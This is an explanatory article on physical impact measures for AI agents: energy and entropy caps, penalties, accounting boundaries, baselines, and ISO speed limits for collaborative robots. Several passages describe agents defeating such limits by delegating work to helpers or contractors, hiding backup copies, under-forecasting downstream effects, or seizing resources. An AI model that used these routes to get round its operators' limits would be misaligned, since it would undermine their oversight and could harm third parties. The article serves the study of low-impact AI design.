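# Energy use, entropy production and matter moved as measures of an AI agent's impact

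## What a physical limit on an AI agent is meant to do

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as driving a robot's motors or sending commands over a network. A physical limit restricts the energy the agent uses, the entropy it produces, the matter it moves or the computation it runs. The hope is that a tight limit will keep the agent's effect on the world small, so its designers don't have to foresee every kind of harm it could do.

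The proposal is an offshoot of research on low-impact agents. Researchers in that field look for an impact measure, a number for how much an agent changes the world, whether for good or ill. Most published measures are abstract. Some, for example, track how many situations the agent could still bring about after it has acted. Energy, entropy, mass and computation are physical proxies for impact.

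### A cauldron and 981 joules

The usual illustration of the problem comes from a talk that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave at Stanford University in May 2016. In the abridged transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016), a robot has to fill a cauldron, scoring 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. The scene is from the Disney film *Fantasia*, where an enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the cauldron overflows.

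The score has two faults. First, it leaves out nearly everything people care about: neither a flooded workshop nor, far worse, a death would change it. This omission does little damage while the robot can only fill the cauldron or leave it, but becomes dangerous once the robot has other options. Second, the score gives the robot no reason to stop. The robot can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, so adding one more bucket always makes success slightly more likely.

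Suppose the cauldron holds 100 litres and the water has to rise by 1 metre. That much water has a mass of 100 kilograms, so lifting it takes at least 100 × 9.81 × 1 = 981 joules (mass times gravitational acceleration times height). A joule is about the energy needed to lift a 100-gram apple by a metre. Friction in a real pump would raise the total. A robot that pours a thousand cauldrons' worth of water needs at least 981,000 joules, and a meter on its power supply would show that it had used far more energy than filling one cauldron requires.

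### Penalties, caps and doing nothing

Yudkowsky's first repair is to subtract impact from the score, so that the robot prefers to fill the cauldron with as little other change as possible. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most such proposals. Simplified, it is:

score = V − λ × I

V is the task value, here 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. I is the impact, or how far events depart from some reference course. The weight λ (lambda) is zero or more, and it sets how much task value the agent will give up to avoid one unit of impact. If I is in joules and V is a plain number, λ has the unit "per joule". The subtracted term is a penalty.

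The number of times the robot fills the cauldron depends on λ. Suppose that one filling leaves the robot 99% sure the cauldron is full, a second raises that to 99.9% and a third to 99.99%, and that each filling uses 981 joules. With λ at 0.0001 per joule, the penalty for each filling is 0.098 points. The first filling adds 0.99 points to the expected score and the second only 0.009, so the robot fills the cauldron once and stops, as intended. With λ a hundred times smaller, the penalty is about 0.001 points, less than the second filling adds, so the robot fills the cauldron again and spills 100 litres on the floor. With λ at 0.002, the penalty is 1.96 points, more than the robot can gain from the task, so it does nothing.

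The task value also needs an upper limit. If the robot earned a point for every cauldron filled, then at λ = 0.0001 each cauldron would add 1 to the task value and incur a penalty of 0.098, so the robot would keep filling cauldrons forever despite the penalty. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) ask for a bounded task value so that a large enough gain cannot outweigh the penalty for a large impact.

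A cap, by contrast, is a hard limit on the quantity, which the agent may not exceed whatever it would gain by doing so. A cap of 2,000 joules allows one filling with a wasteful pump, or two with a perfect one, and it applies even to the robot with the unbounded score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) mentions both forms: a preference for achieving the goal with few side effects, and a limited "budget" of impact. The drawback of a cap is that it gives the agent no reason to use less than the limit. A robot that has filled the cauldron with 981 joules can still use another 1,019. Whoever sets the cap also has to know roughly how much energy the task requires, since any cap below 981 joules forbids it.

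Setting λ is no easier. Lindner and colleagues point out that where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, a penalty on all change tends to make an agent do nothing, and lowering λ until it acts may also allow real damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the agent runs instead of fixing it beforehand, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. These guarantees apply to whatever score the designers chose to calibrate, so they don't correct for a poor proxy.

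Both forms usually need a reference course of events, most often the null action, in which the agent does nothing. Amodei and colleagues explain why this is better than comparing with the state of the world at the start. An agent penalized for every difference from the starting state has a reason to resist changes it did not cause, including those made by people. Comparing with the null action excludes those changes.

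"Nothing" is hard to define. For a robot, it could mean moving no motor, but a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid the sudden stop by comparing with a world in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. In the cauldron example, the water stays where it is under either definition.

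### Why leave human values out

A designer could forbid the flood directly, by subtracting points for water on the floor, then for broken furniture, then for injuries, but is unlikely to list every possible harm. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out the office's electrical sockets or damage its walls. Armstrong and Levinstein add that the list must grow with the agent's power. A weak agent needs a rule against killing people, and a stronger one also needs rules against imprisoning them, wearing away their liberty, and doing any other harm its new abilities allow.

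A general measure of change would replace the list. The case for it assumes, as Lindner and colleagues state, that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large, unplanned change will probably make things worse. This assumption is plausible for an office or a workshop, but weaker where the present state is bad, as in a hospital ward. There, a measure that ignores whether a change is good penalizes the agent for an improvement someone wanted.

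A deeper objection is that no measure can separate big changes from small ones without some idea of what matters. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that, physically, everything done or left undone has some effect on the whole future. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, conclude from the same fact that a meaningful measure depends on which changes humans care about. If they are right, choosing a physical proxy is itself a value judgment, because it treats every joule or kilogram as equally important.

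### What physics seems to offer

Physical quantities are attractive partly because the alternatives are so hard to compute. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by a huge set of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and requiring that the AI leave their probabilities nearly unchanged. They expect to need millions of these variables, if not billions, to hold a superintelligent AI. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that existing impact measures need an observable world, which confines them to simple settings such as grid worlds, small simulations in which a program can read off the state of every square. By contrast, someone can fit a power meter to a robot in a building that nobody has modelled.

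Physical quantities also have units, which settles some questions that abstract measures leave open. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how a designer represents the world. An energy measure records only the fan's power draw in watts. In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky describes a worse instability in a measure that counts the things an action disturbs. The measure works until the agent learns about gravity and finds that every movement of a hand tugs on the Moon. Every action then disturbs everything, so all actions receive the same penalty. Measuring how much an action disturbs things, instead of how many things it disturbs, avoids this problem because the energy that passes between hand and Moon is negligible. Yudkowsky's next proposal, the distance that every particle moves, also measures an amount,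 but it has other problems. One reply to the talk suggested penalizing the agent instead for the extra energy its actions consume or the extra entropy they create.

The strongest reason to limit an agent's energy use is that large-scale destruction usually takes a lot of energy. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI with the goal of making paperclips that takes over the Earth's resources and sets off to colonise other planets. That would take far more energy than running a paperclip factory. If great harm always took a lot of energy, a low cap would rule it out without a list of things the agent must not break or a theory of value. But the evidence shows only that it usually does. A wooden match can burn down the workshop, yet it releases only roughly 1,000 joules, about as much energy as it takes to fill the cauldron.

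### Energy, entropy and the price of a bit

Energy is the capacity to heat things or to do work such as lifting and pushing. Its total amount never changes, so "using" energy means converting it from one form to another. When the cauldron tips over and its water falls back a metre, the 981 joules end up as heat that slightly warms the water and the floor.

Free energy, the part of a system's energy that can still do work, does disappear. Online discussions of AI often call it "negentropy". The raised water had 981 joules of it, which a small water wheel could have captured. Heat at room temperature has none, because an engine can only run on a difference in temperature. Cooling 100 litres of water by one degree would release about 420,000 joules, more than 400 times the energy of the lift, but an engine could not use that heat if the water and the room were equally warm.

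Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's particles are compatible with its visible state. If there are W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is k_B ln W, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. (Kelvins measure temperature from absolute zero; 300 kelvin is a warm room.) Heat carries entropy equal to the heat divided by the temperature. If 981 joules flow from a boiler at 400 kelvin into a room at 300 kelvin, the boiler loses 2.45 joules per kelvin of entropy and the room gains 3.27. The difference, 0.82 joules per kelvin, is newly created entropy, called the entropy production. Every real process has positive entropy production, which would be zero only in an ideal, reversible process.

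In surroundings at a steady temperature, the free energy destroyed equals that temperature times the entropy produced. The spill destroys 981 joules of free energy at 300 kelvin, so it produces 3.27 joules per kelvin of entropy. An ideal lift uses 981 joules but produces no entropy, so it counts toward a limit on energy use but not toward a limit on entropy production.

Computation also has a physical lower limit on energy use. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvin this Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Present computers release far more heat per bit erased. The limit is so small that a computer operating at it could use the energy needed to fill one cauldron to erase about 3.4 × 10^23 bits, or 43 billion terabytes.

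### What the agent consumes and what it changes

A limit may apply to what the agent itself consumes, or to what changes in the world because of it. Suppose a robot sets fire to a workshop by striking a match, which takes it about 1,000 joules. If the workshop contains a tonne of dry timber, the fire releases roughly 16 billion joules, none of which came from the robot's battery. The fire would exceed a limit on energy released because of the robot, even though the robot stayed within a cap on its own consumption.

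The wider account is harder to apply. A meter can measure what the robot consumed, but what the robot changed is the difference between the actual world and one in which the robot did nothing. That second world never happened, so somebody has to predict it with a model. Much of the appeal of physical quantities was that they are easy to measure, which is true only under the narrow account.

Existing proposals tend to measure an agent's effects on the world outside it. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the AI's own electricity use from their variables, since it differs merely because the AI is on, though they would accept the electricity use of a whole county. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scheme for pricing the risks of software agents. The scheme counts payments, emails and database writes that differ from the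 null action and that the agent cannot freely reverse, but it does not price internal reasoning. A cap on computation, by contrast, counts the agent's reasoning and ignores these external effects.

Naiff and Goel divide the problem of low impact into choosing a baseline, choosing a measure and predicting an action's effects. For a physical limit, four questions are more useful.

1. What does it count? The ideal lift costs 981 joules on an energy account and nothing on an entropy account.
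2. For whom does it count? Every limit needs an accounting boundary, the line that settles which energy, entropy or matter goes on the agent's bill, and people disagree about whether that bill should include the power station or the contractor the agent hires.
3. Against which baseline? The null action is simple for a cauldron and treacherous for a moving car.
4. Does the quantity rise with harm? For the flood it does, since a thousand cauldrons of water cost a thousand times as much as one. For the match it does only on the wider account, and an email that ruins someone may hardly register on either.

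## Deciding whose energy counts, and compared with what

Before anyone can enforce an energy limit, they have to decide whose energy use to attribute to the agent and how much energy counts as no impact. Most of the arguments about these questions appear in two threads from early 2012 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Stuart Armstrong, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started both. He posted *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* on 27 January and, within about a month, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, which asked for help in defining low impact in a way a computer could calculate. The participants ran no experiments, but they found several flaws in one another's proposals.

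### A question with an energy limit

An oracle, as LessWrong's *Oracle AI* describes it, is a superintelligent system that only answers questions and can't otherwise act in the world. It could still do damage if it sought more computing power to make its answers more accurate. One commenter imagined asking it for 1 + 1. Like the cauldron robot, the oracle can never be quite certain, so it devotes every resource it can get to searching for a contradiction in the Peano axioms, the usual foundations of arithmetic. Another commenter replied that no company would build such a machine, because a company selling answers wouldn't let the first customer's question use up everything. That seems right for 1 + 1, but it is less reassuring for hard questions, where more computing does improve the answer.

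Someone then proposed adding the condition "Consuming no more than 100 kWh of energy (gross, total)" to each question. The proposer couldn't think of any really dangerous attack that this would still allow, but expected to have missed some. Because the cap applies to gross consumption, a robot that draws 150 kWh and returns 60 kWh from a solar panel would break it, even though its net consumption is only 90 kWh.

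A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy that a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules, so the cap is 3.6 × 10^8 joules. About 11 litres of petrol contain that much. With it, an agent could do any one of these things:

- fill the cauldron about 367,000 times, which takes enough water for nearly 15 Olympic swimming pools
- release as much energy as about 86 kilograms of TNT
- erase about 10^29 bits, if its computer worked at the Landauer limit
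- run a machine as efficient as a human brain, which needs about 20 watts, for almost seven months.

So the cap would stop an oracle from turning the planet into a computer, but it would hardly hinder one that set out to flood a workshop or blow up a house. A tighter cap would help. If the operators know a question takes about 1 kWh of computing, they can allow 2 kWh instead of 100.

### What the other commenters found wrong with it

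The first objection was to the word "consuming". Energy never disappears, so "consumed" has no meaning until somebody draws a boundary and counts the energy that crosses it. The commenter who raised this suspected that drawing the boundary correctly might be as hard as giving an AI goals compatible with human ones.

The proposer asked whether the ambiguity would let the AI do anything it liked or make it refuse to act because it didn't know what "consumed" meant. Either could happen if the AI has to interpret an English sentence. With a meter and a cut-off switch, the operators decide what "consumed" means when they choose where to install the meter.

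The proposer also wondered whether entropy would work better. Free energy can at least run out, but switching to entropy doesn't settle how much of it to count as the AI's. The commenter replied that every simple rule they knew of either leaves trivial loopholes or attributes to the AI much of the energy or entropy in its future light cone, the region that a light signal from it could ever reach. That total is enormous and is a poor measure of how much harm the AI can do.

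Another suggestion in the thread shows how much the choice of boundary can change a measurement. A commenter wanted to test the oracle's understanding of limits by asking whether it would use more than 1 watt, 1 cubic foot or 10^27 atoms to work out 1 + 1. That many silicon atoms weigh about 47 kilograms, which is more than enough for a computer. But the commenter noted that the oracle might answer yes if it included the sun because the sun was its power source. The sun contains about 10^57 atoms, so including it would bring the count to about 10^30 times the limit.

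One critic wrote that an agent can rearrange a lot of the world for 100 kWh, and can also use the energy to create a helper that does the work and brings back the answer. A software agent may need very little energy to create one. Copying a program onto another company's 10-kilowatt server uses a negligible amount, but the server then uses 87,600 kWh in a year, or 876 times the cap. The proposer answered that the word "total" already covered this, since it limits how much the agent can reorganise. But if "total" includes the helper's energy, the cap applies to the consequences of what the oracle does, which a meter on the oracle can't measure.

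The critic next objected that any act, however small, eventually influences the world by more than 100 kWh, so nothing separates ordinary side effects from deliberate manipulation. Suppose the oracle's answer makes a researcher sneeze, and weeks later the disturbed air determines whether a hurricane forms. A hurricane releases roughly 5 × 10^19 joules of heat a day, so a single sneeze could exceed the cap if the account covers everything that turns out differently.

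*The mathematics of reduced impact* offers a partial answer. Armstrong estimates the probability of each future with the AI and without it, and only then takes the difference. Suppose a hurricane has a 1% chance of occurring on a given day, with or without the sneeze. The expected energy is the same in both cases, so no energy is counted against the AI. If he instead estimated how much the two worlds will differ, he would find that the hurricane occurs in one but not the other roughly 2% of the time. The expected difference would then be about 10^18 joules, nearly three billion times the cap.

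Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped Armstrong with the post, defended this approach in the comments. He argued that when a chaotic system has many random inputs, changing one of them barely shifts the probabilities. This argument deals with accidental effects that nobody can foresee, but not with effects that a good forecaster can foresee. One commenter imagined an oracle whose yes-or-no answer amounts to a proof, which leads to new physics and then to a new way of producing energy. The expected change in that case is huge, so the cap would forbid the answer even if everybody wanted it.

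The last objection was that checking also uses energy. The oracle uses energy to find an answer, somebody uses more to verify that it stayed under the limit, and verifying the verification uses more still. One critic saw this as an endless series of restrictions. Another commenter replied that for many search methods it is easy to compute an upper bound in advance. For example, if a program tries at most a million candidates and each takes at most 50 joules, it will use at most 50 million joules, or about 14 kWh.

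The regress is the weakest of the objections, since even an endless tower of checkers need not use much energy. Suppose each checker uses 1% as much energy as the thing it checks. An oracle that uses 99 kWh then needs 0.99 kWh of checking, which needs 0.0099 kWh of checking, and so on, for a total of exactly 100 kWh. It would be simpler to run the oracle from a battery that holds 100 kWh, since a battery can't supply more than it holds. But this works only if the oracle has no other source of power, so the operators still have to decide where to draw the boundary.

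### Paperclips minus free energy

The second thread was about a penalty instead of a cap. Its example was Clippy, an imaginary AI that would fill the universe with paperclips if nothing stopped it. A commenter suggested scoring Clippy on the number of paperclips it makes minus the negentropy (free energy) it uses. Clippy should then stop when the penalty for making another clip would be greater than the clip's value.

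Whether Clippy stops depends on the form of the two terms. If one is simply subtracted from the other, Clippy is like the robot that earned a point for every cauldron, and it never stops as long as each clip adds more to its score than the free energy used to make it takes away. It stops only if each new clip comes to require more free energy, perhaps because Clippy has used up the nearby wire.

The same commenter therefore offered a safer version, with a concave function of the number of clips and a convex function of the free energy used. Each extra clip then adds less to the score than the one before, and each extra joule subtracts more. For example, suppose n clips add 20√n points, using E megajoules of free energy subtracts 50E² points, and each clip takes 0.01 megajoules to make.

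| Clip | Points it adds | Points its free energy costs |
|---|---|---|
| 25th | 2.02 | 0.25 |
| 100th | 1.003 | 0.995 |
| 101st | 0.998 | 1.005 |
| 400th | 0.50 | 4.00 |

The hundredth clip is the last one worth making, so Clippy stops after using 1 megajoule. The calculation is sound as long as it counts all the free energy that Clippy uses and none that anyone else uses.

### Bill for everything, or bill for the battery

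A commenter replied to this proposal with a dilemma. If the score subtracts all the free energy that anyone in the universe uses, Clippy will stop making clips at some point, but it also has a reason to take over the universe so that nobody else can use any. If the score subtracts only what Clippy takes from a local supply that its designers had in mind, Clippy has a reason to take energy from somewhere else, or to get other agents to make the clips with resources that the score doesn't count. The commenter asked whether there was a simple third option.

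A power station with an output of 1 gigawatt delivers a million megajoules in about 17 minutes. If that energy counts as Clippy's, the convex penalty is already so steep that making the next clip adds about a million points to it, while even the first clip earns only 20. Clippy therefore makes no clips and scores far better by shutting down the power station. The steep penalty that made it stop at a hundred clips now gives it a reason to interfere with other people.

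Suppose Clippy finds a way to draw 90% of its free energy from a neighbour's supply. Under the local account, each clip then adds only 1,000 joules to Clippy's counted use, so it stops at about 2,154 clips instead of 100. Its real use rises from 1 megajoule to 21.5, but the local account counts only 2.2. If Clippy can draw all of its energy from the neighbour, it never stops.

The proposer of the negentropy score defended it in several ways. One was to calculate the free energy used separately for each means the agent has of affecting the world. This is manageable for a machine with one motor, but the proposer admitted that a full agent has many such means and can move free energy between them. The proposer also argued that Clippy might try to get others to do its work, but would learn from experience not to bother if this was inefficient. The critic answered that efficiency depends on what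 you divide by. If the denominator leaves out other people's energy, delegation will look very efficient however much experience Clippy has.

A better defence of counting only Clippy's own energy use was that it makes other people safer in one respect. If everyone's use counts against Clippy, it has a reason to kill a neighbour who might use a lot of free energy. If only its own use counts, the neighbour is a potential ally who might do some work while adding little to Clippy's total. The critic didn't dispute this, but still wanted Clippy to be held responsible for paperclips that other people make because it influenced them.

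The remaining idea was to make the agent care only about an assigned region and its boundary. Another commenter objected that an agent with no stake in the rest of the universe has no reason to leave it alone, and might convert it into computers to serve its own region better. The defender suggested a boundary condition, for instance that the agent must not trust any computation done outside the region. The objector then described an agent that builds self-replicating microscopic robots and installs a mechanism to keep them from multiplying out of control inside its region, but nothing restrains them outside it.

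This exchange supports a narrow boundary only for agents that can't act beyond it. A robot arm bolted to the floor of a locked room can't do much to the neighbour's power supply, so a limit on its own consumption and a fence may be enough. An agent with an internet connection can't be confined to a physical area in the same way. The more able it is to persuade or pay others, or to copy itself, the more of its work it can do with energy that is counted as someone else's.

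### Three places to draw the line

Short of the whole universe, a designer has roughly three choices. The bill can cover the agent's own power supply, the site where it works, or everything that happens downstream of its actions. A cap of 100 kWh gives different verdicts on the same plans, with pumping costed at the bare minimum of 981 joules per cauldron:

| Plan | Own supply | Site | Everything downstream |
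|---|---|---|---|
| Pour 300,000 cauldrons of water over the workshop | 82 kWh: allowed | 82 kWh: allowed | 82 kWh: allowed |
| Strike a match beside a tonne of dry timber | 0.0003 kWh: allowed | 4,400 kWh: forbidden | 4,400 kWh: forbidden |
| Email a contractor in another town to pump 500,000 cauldrons | almost nothing: allowed | almost nothing: allowed | 136 kWh: forbidden |
| Email the council a good plan for a new electric bus route | almost nothing: allowed | almost nothing: allowed | over 100 kWh a day: forbidden |

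The cap is too loose to stop the flood, wherever the boundary is drawn. It is too strict in the case of the bus route, because the only way of counting energy that catches the contractor also forbids this useful change.

The agent's own energy supply is the easiest to monitor, but a low meter reading can mean that the agent is using other people's power to get the work done. An auditor can detect this when the job has a known physical minimum. Filling ten thousand cauldrons takes at least 9.81 million joules of lifting, or about 2.7 kWh, so if the robot's meter shows 1 kWh, some other machine or person lifted most of the water. Nobody can calculate such a minimum for persuading a contractor, so in that case the auditor has to check the contractor's invoices and electricity bills.

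A site account includes the fire only if it covers fuel already on the premises. A meter at the gate would miss the fire because the timber arrived before the agent did, so the auditor has to add the energy that crosses the fence to the fuel that disappears from the stores. A site account also counts the energy used by the agent's colleagues against the agent. If one of them runs a 2-kilowatt heater for eight hours, the agent has 16 kWh less to use, which gives it a small reason to switch the heater off. Failure may therefore show as an unexplained fall in other people's consumption. Work that has moved off the site shows instead as messages and payments, followed by a rise in consumption elsewhere.

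Downstream energy use can't be measured in advance, so applying the cap depends on a forecast. If one model predicts that an email will lead to 90 kWh of energy use and another predicts 9,000, whether the email is within the cap depends on who chooses the model. An agent that supplies its own forecasts has an incentive to make them low. An auditor could compare past forecasts with actual consumption. It would be a bad sign if forecasts were repeatedly just under the cap and consumption was then much higher, or if the agent refused nearly every request because it could foresee some large use of energy eventually resulting from it.

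Counting downstream effects also requires a time limit. Christiano suggested counting only what happens outside the oracle's box during the next hour. The operators would destroy everything in the box except the memory that held the answer, wait for the hour to end, and then read it. The oracle would then have no reason to suppress the effects of a useful answer. He acknowledged that the AI could send out helpers that wait an hour before acting, although he thought this would be hard to do without some predictable effect in the meantime. He was also sceptical that anyone could define "the inside of the box" for an AI.

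We can't use physics to choose among these boundaries. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna said that it is probably impossible to construct a useful impact measure that is value-agnostic, meaning independent of what people want. She mentioned Armstrong's example of a bucket of water, in which you need to know something about human preferences. Tipping over a bucket releases the same few joules whether it holds rainwater or the only sample from a year-long experiment. Deciding to count the energy used by the contractor's pump, but not the council's bus, as part of the agent's impact requires the same sort of judgment, however accurately the energy is measured.

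### Counting from zero or from inaction

When a meter measures the agent's own electricity supply, the natural baseline is zero. If the meter shows 40 kWh, the agent has used 40 kWh, and nobody needs to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

For a whole site, the account has to compare the day's actual energy use with what the site would have used under the null action, not with zero. Measured from zero, a workshop that uses 500 kWh a day for heating and machinery would exceed a daily cap of 100 kWh before anyone switched the agent on. If the workshop would have used 500 kWh without the agent and in fact uses 560, the agent accounts for the extra 60. But the 500 is a forecast. If ordinary daily use varies with a standard deviation of 50 kWh, an idle agent will appear to exceed its cap about one day in 44. The cap can't usefully be much smaller than the error in the baseline.

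Armstrong's post specifies exactly what triggers the null action. A "master" AI writes the code of a "disciple" AI and sends it along a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The master compares its predictions for the world where the code is erased, which is the null world, with its predictions for the world where the code arrives. Armstrong and Levinstein later proposed a comparison with much the same structure, using a world where nobody ever managed to switch the AI on.

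Even a precise null action isn't neutral. One commenter pointed out that an oracle that turns itself off changes the future, perhaps more than most of its answers would have. Its makers will try another plan, probably another AI with different restrictions, which the oracle can't control. The reply was that the baseline already includes this. If the makers can't tell a deliberate silence from a random erasure, they react to both the same way, so the difference between the two is zero and the AI incurs no penalty for silence.

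Making the null world the target gives the agent a reason to restore it. In Yudkowsky's example, an oracle's answer makes someone sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. Christiano's reply relied on a bounded score. If the task is worth at most 1 point and doing nothing carries no penalty, the agent will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The designers then only have to make sure that the penalty for breaking out and destroying a state is above 1.

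An impact measure can keep later deviations from cancelling earlier ones by taking the largest deviation at any moment. Armstrong proposed this so that an AI that seizes the world and tidies up afterwards is still penalized for the seizure. In energy terms, an agent that adds 300 kWh to a site's use on Monday and suppresses 300 kWh on Tuesday has a net effect of zero, but its largest daily deviation is 300 kWh. A net measure can also reward an agent for pushing entropy below the baseline. A commenter objected to using the maximum because the world will look very different in a hundred million years if people use the AI for anything at all, and that distant deviation would be larger than any earlier one. The suggested repair was to give later moments exponentially less weight, but this also reduces the penalty for slow harm.

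The measured impact also depends on when inaction is assumed to begin. Suppose the agent switches on a 5-kilowatt heater on Monday and leaves it running for 30 days, using 3,600 kWh. Compared with a world where the agent did nothing from Monday on, all 3,600 kWh count towards its impact. If each day is instead compared with doing nothing from that morning, only Monday's 120 kWh count, because from Tuesday on the heater would keep running even if the agent did nothing. The fixed starting point counts all the heater's energy use, but it requires a forecast that moves further from the real world every day. The question was still open in July 2020. LessWrong's *Impact Regularization* records posts from that month by Krakovna on the trade-offs between baselines and by Armstrong on the inconsistencies they produce over time.

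### When another agent would have done it anyway

A null-action baseline fails when another agent would take over the work. For example, two robots, A and B, share the job of pumping water, which takes 150 kWh in all. Each normally uses 75 kWh, but if either stops, the other does the whole job.

The site uses 150 kWh when A works. If A stays idle, B does everything and the total is still 150 kWh, so A's measured impact on the site's energy use is zero. The same calculation gives zero for B. Each robot therefore stays within a cap of 100 kWh, or even 1 kWh, while together they use 150 kWh that nobody would have used if both had stayed idle. Armstrong first noticed this problem. It applies equally to harmful jobs. If B would have burned down the workshop anyway, A's measured impact is zero when A burns it down.

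The substitute needn't exist at the start. An agent could build a backup early on, when doing so adds little to its measured impact. From then on, the work of either one would appear to have little impact, because the other would have done it anyway. The makers can also create this problem by accident. If they respond to a failed AI by switching on an identical one, the null world contains nearly everything the first AI would have done, and the first AI's measured impact shrinks towards zero.

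An obvious fix is to compare with a world in which both robots are idle, which gives a joint total of 150 kWh. The designer could divide this using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each member adds over every order in which the group could have formed. Whichever robot comes first adds 150 kWh and the other adds nothing, so each is assigned 75 kWh. But the designer has to know which agents belong to the group, and won't know about a backup that the first agent has hidden on a rented server. The number of combinations to forecast also doubles with each added agent, so a group of 20 needs more than a million forecasts.

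A meter on each robot's battery avoids all this. The meters show 75 kWh each for A and B, regardless of what either would have done without the other.

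## Energy budgets for robots, where harm is mechanical

Metering a robot's own energy works best when the harm comes directly from the robot's motion. The clearest case is an industrial arm working next to a person. If the arm hits the person, the injury depends on force, pressure and energy, and the arm's controller can limit all three.

A moving arm has a kinetic energy of ½mv², where v is its speed and m is its effective mass, the mass a person would feel at the point of contact. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) estimates the effective mass as half the mass of the moving parts plus the load. By this estimate, an arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has an effective mass of 10 kg. It carries 0.31 joules at 0.25 m/s and 11 joules at 1.5 m/s, because six times the speed means 36 times the energy. The 100 kWh cap from the oracle discussion is 32 million times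 the energy at the higher speed. A limit meant to prevent injuries therefore has to apply to the arm's motion at each moment, not to its electricity use over a whole job.

### From pain to a speed limit

In 2016, ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with contact limits for robots that share a workspace with people instead of working in a cage. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct how ISO arrived at these limits. The main evidence is a study in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which each place began to hurt. For blows lasting less than half a second, ISO doubles the permitted force, except on the face, forehead and skull. In 2025, ISO copied the limits unchanged into an annex of its revised main standard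 for robot installations, ISO 10218-2. The revision also stopped classing robots themselves as collaborative, and now only a whole application, including the tool, the task and the surroundings, can qualify.

Pain is a cautious basis for a limit because it normally starts before injury. Direct evidence about mild injuries is scarce, since most injury figures come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. But the Mainz volunteers were healthy adults under pressure applied slowly, and the doubling for short blows rests on other studies. According to the specification, its data are limited and the values may change.

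To turn a force limit into an energy limit, ISO treats flesh as a spring. A spring of stiffness k that someone presses with force F stores F²/2k of energy, so the largest tolerable force gives a largest tolerable energy. Not all of the arm's kinetic energy goes into the flesh, because a free limb recoils. If the robot's effective mass is M and the limb's is m, the condition is:

½ × Mm/(M + m) × v² ≤ F²/2k

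ISO assigns a human forearm an effective mass of 2 kg. If the forearm can tolerate 160 newtons of slow pressure, and so 320 newtons in a short blow, and has a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, it can absorb up to 1.28 joules in a blow. The 10 kg robot arm transfers 0.05 joules to it at 0.25 m/s and 1.9 joules at 1.5 m/s, so only the slower blow is within the limit. The highest permitted speed is 1.24 m/s.

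A forearm lying against a table can't recoil, so all the robot arm's kinetic energy goes into the flesh. The limit for slow pressure then applies, which is only 0.32 joules, and the robot arm just meets it at 0.25 m/s. ISO's formula still assumes the limb can recoil, so it would permit 0.62 m/s. At that speed, the peak force on a trapped forearm would be about 390 newtons, compared with 160 at 0.25 m/s. Zanella and colleagues warn that ISO's approach may underestimate the risk in such cases.

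They also calculated speed limits for a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-jointed arm common in research, with no tool attached. The averages below are in metres per second.

| Body part | Free to recoil | Trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Chest | 1.55 | 0.76 |
| Forearm or wrist | 1.69 | 0.62 |
| Hand or fingers | 2.21 | 0.57 |

A robot that can't detect which body part it might hit, or whether that part is trapped, has to assume the worst case. Using ISO's estimate of its effective mass, the Panda would have to stay below about 0.10 m/s everywhere. If it could reliably recognise a free arm or torso, it could move more than ten times as fast. A fixed limit is simple to check, but it makes the robot much less useful.

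Even for robots, harm depends on contact area as well as energy. A needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy, but the needle causes sharp pain because it concentrates that energy on a tiny area. The permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, so halving the area halves the permitted force and therefore the permitted speed. Replacing a rounded gripper with a screwdriver can therefore make a safe program unsafe, even if the arm's energy stays the same.

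### How an energy tank works

A speed limit covers the moment before a collision. Many robots also touch things on purpose, to push a plug into a socket or guide someone's hand, and then the controller can keep feeding energy into the contact. Engineers often deal with this by making the robot passive. A system is passive if the energy stored in it never rises by more than the energy that its surroundings supply:

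H(t) − H(0) ≤ ∫ F v dt

H is the stored energy, F is the force the surroundings exert on the robot and v is the speed of the contact point, so F times v is the power flowing into the robot. A spring is passive because it can only give back energy that was put into it, but a motorised arm usually isn't, since its controller can draw on the mains. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* that passivity is attractive because a passive robot stays stable in contact with any passive object, even one that nobody has modelled.

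An energy tank makes the controller obey this rule. It isn't a physical battery but a number in the controller's memory, T, that starts at a chosen number of joules. When the controller applies a force w to an arm moving at speed v, the software subtracts the work done:

dT/dt = −w v

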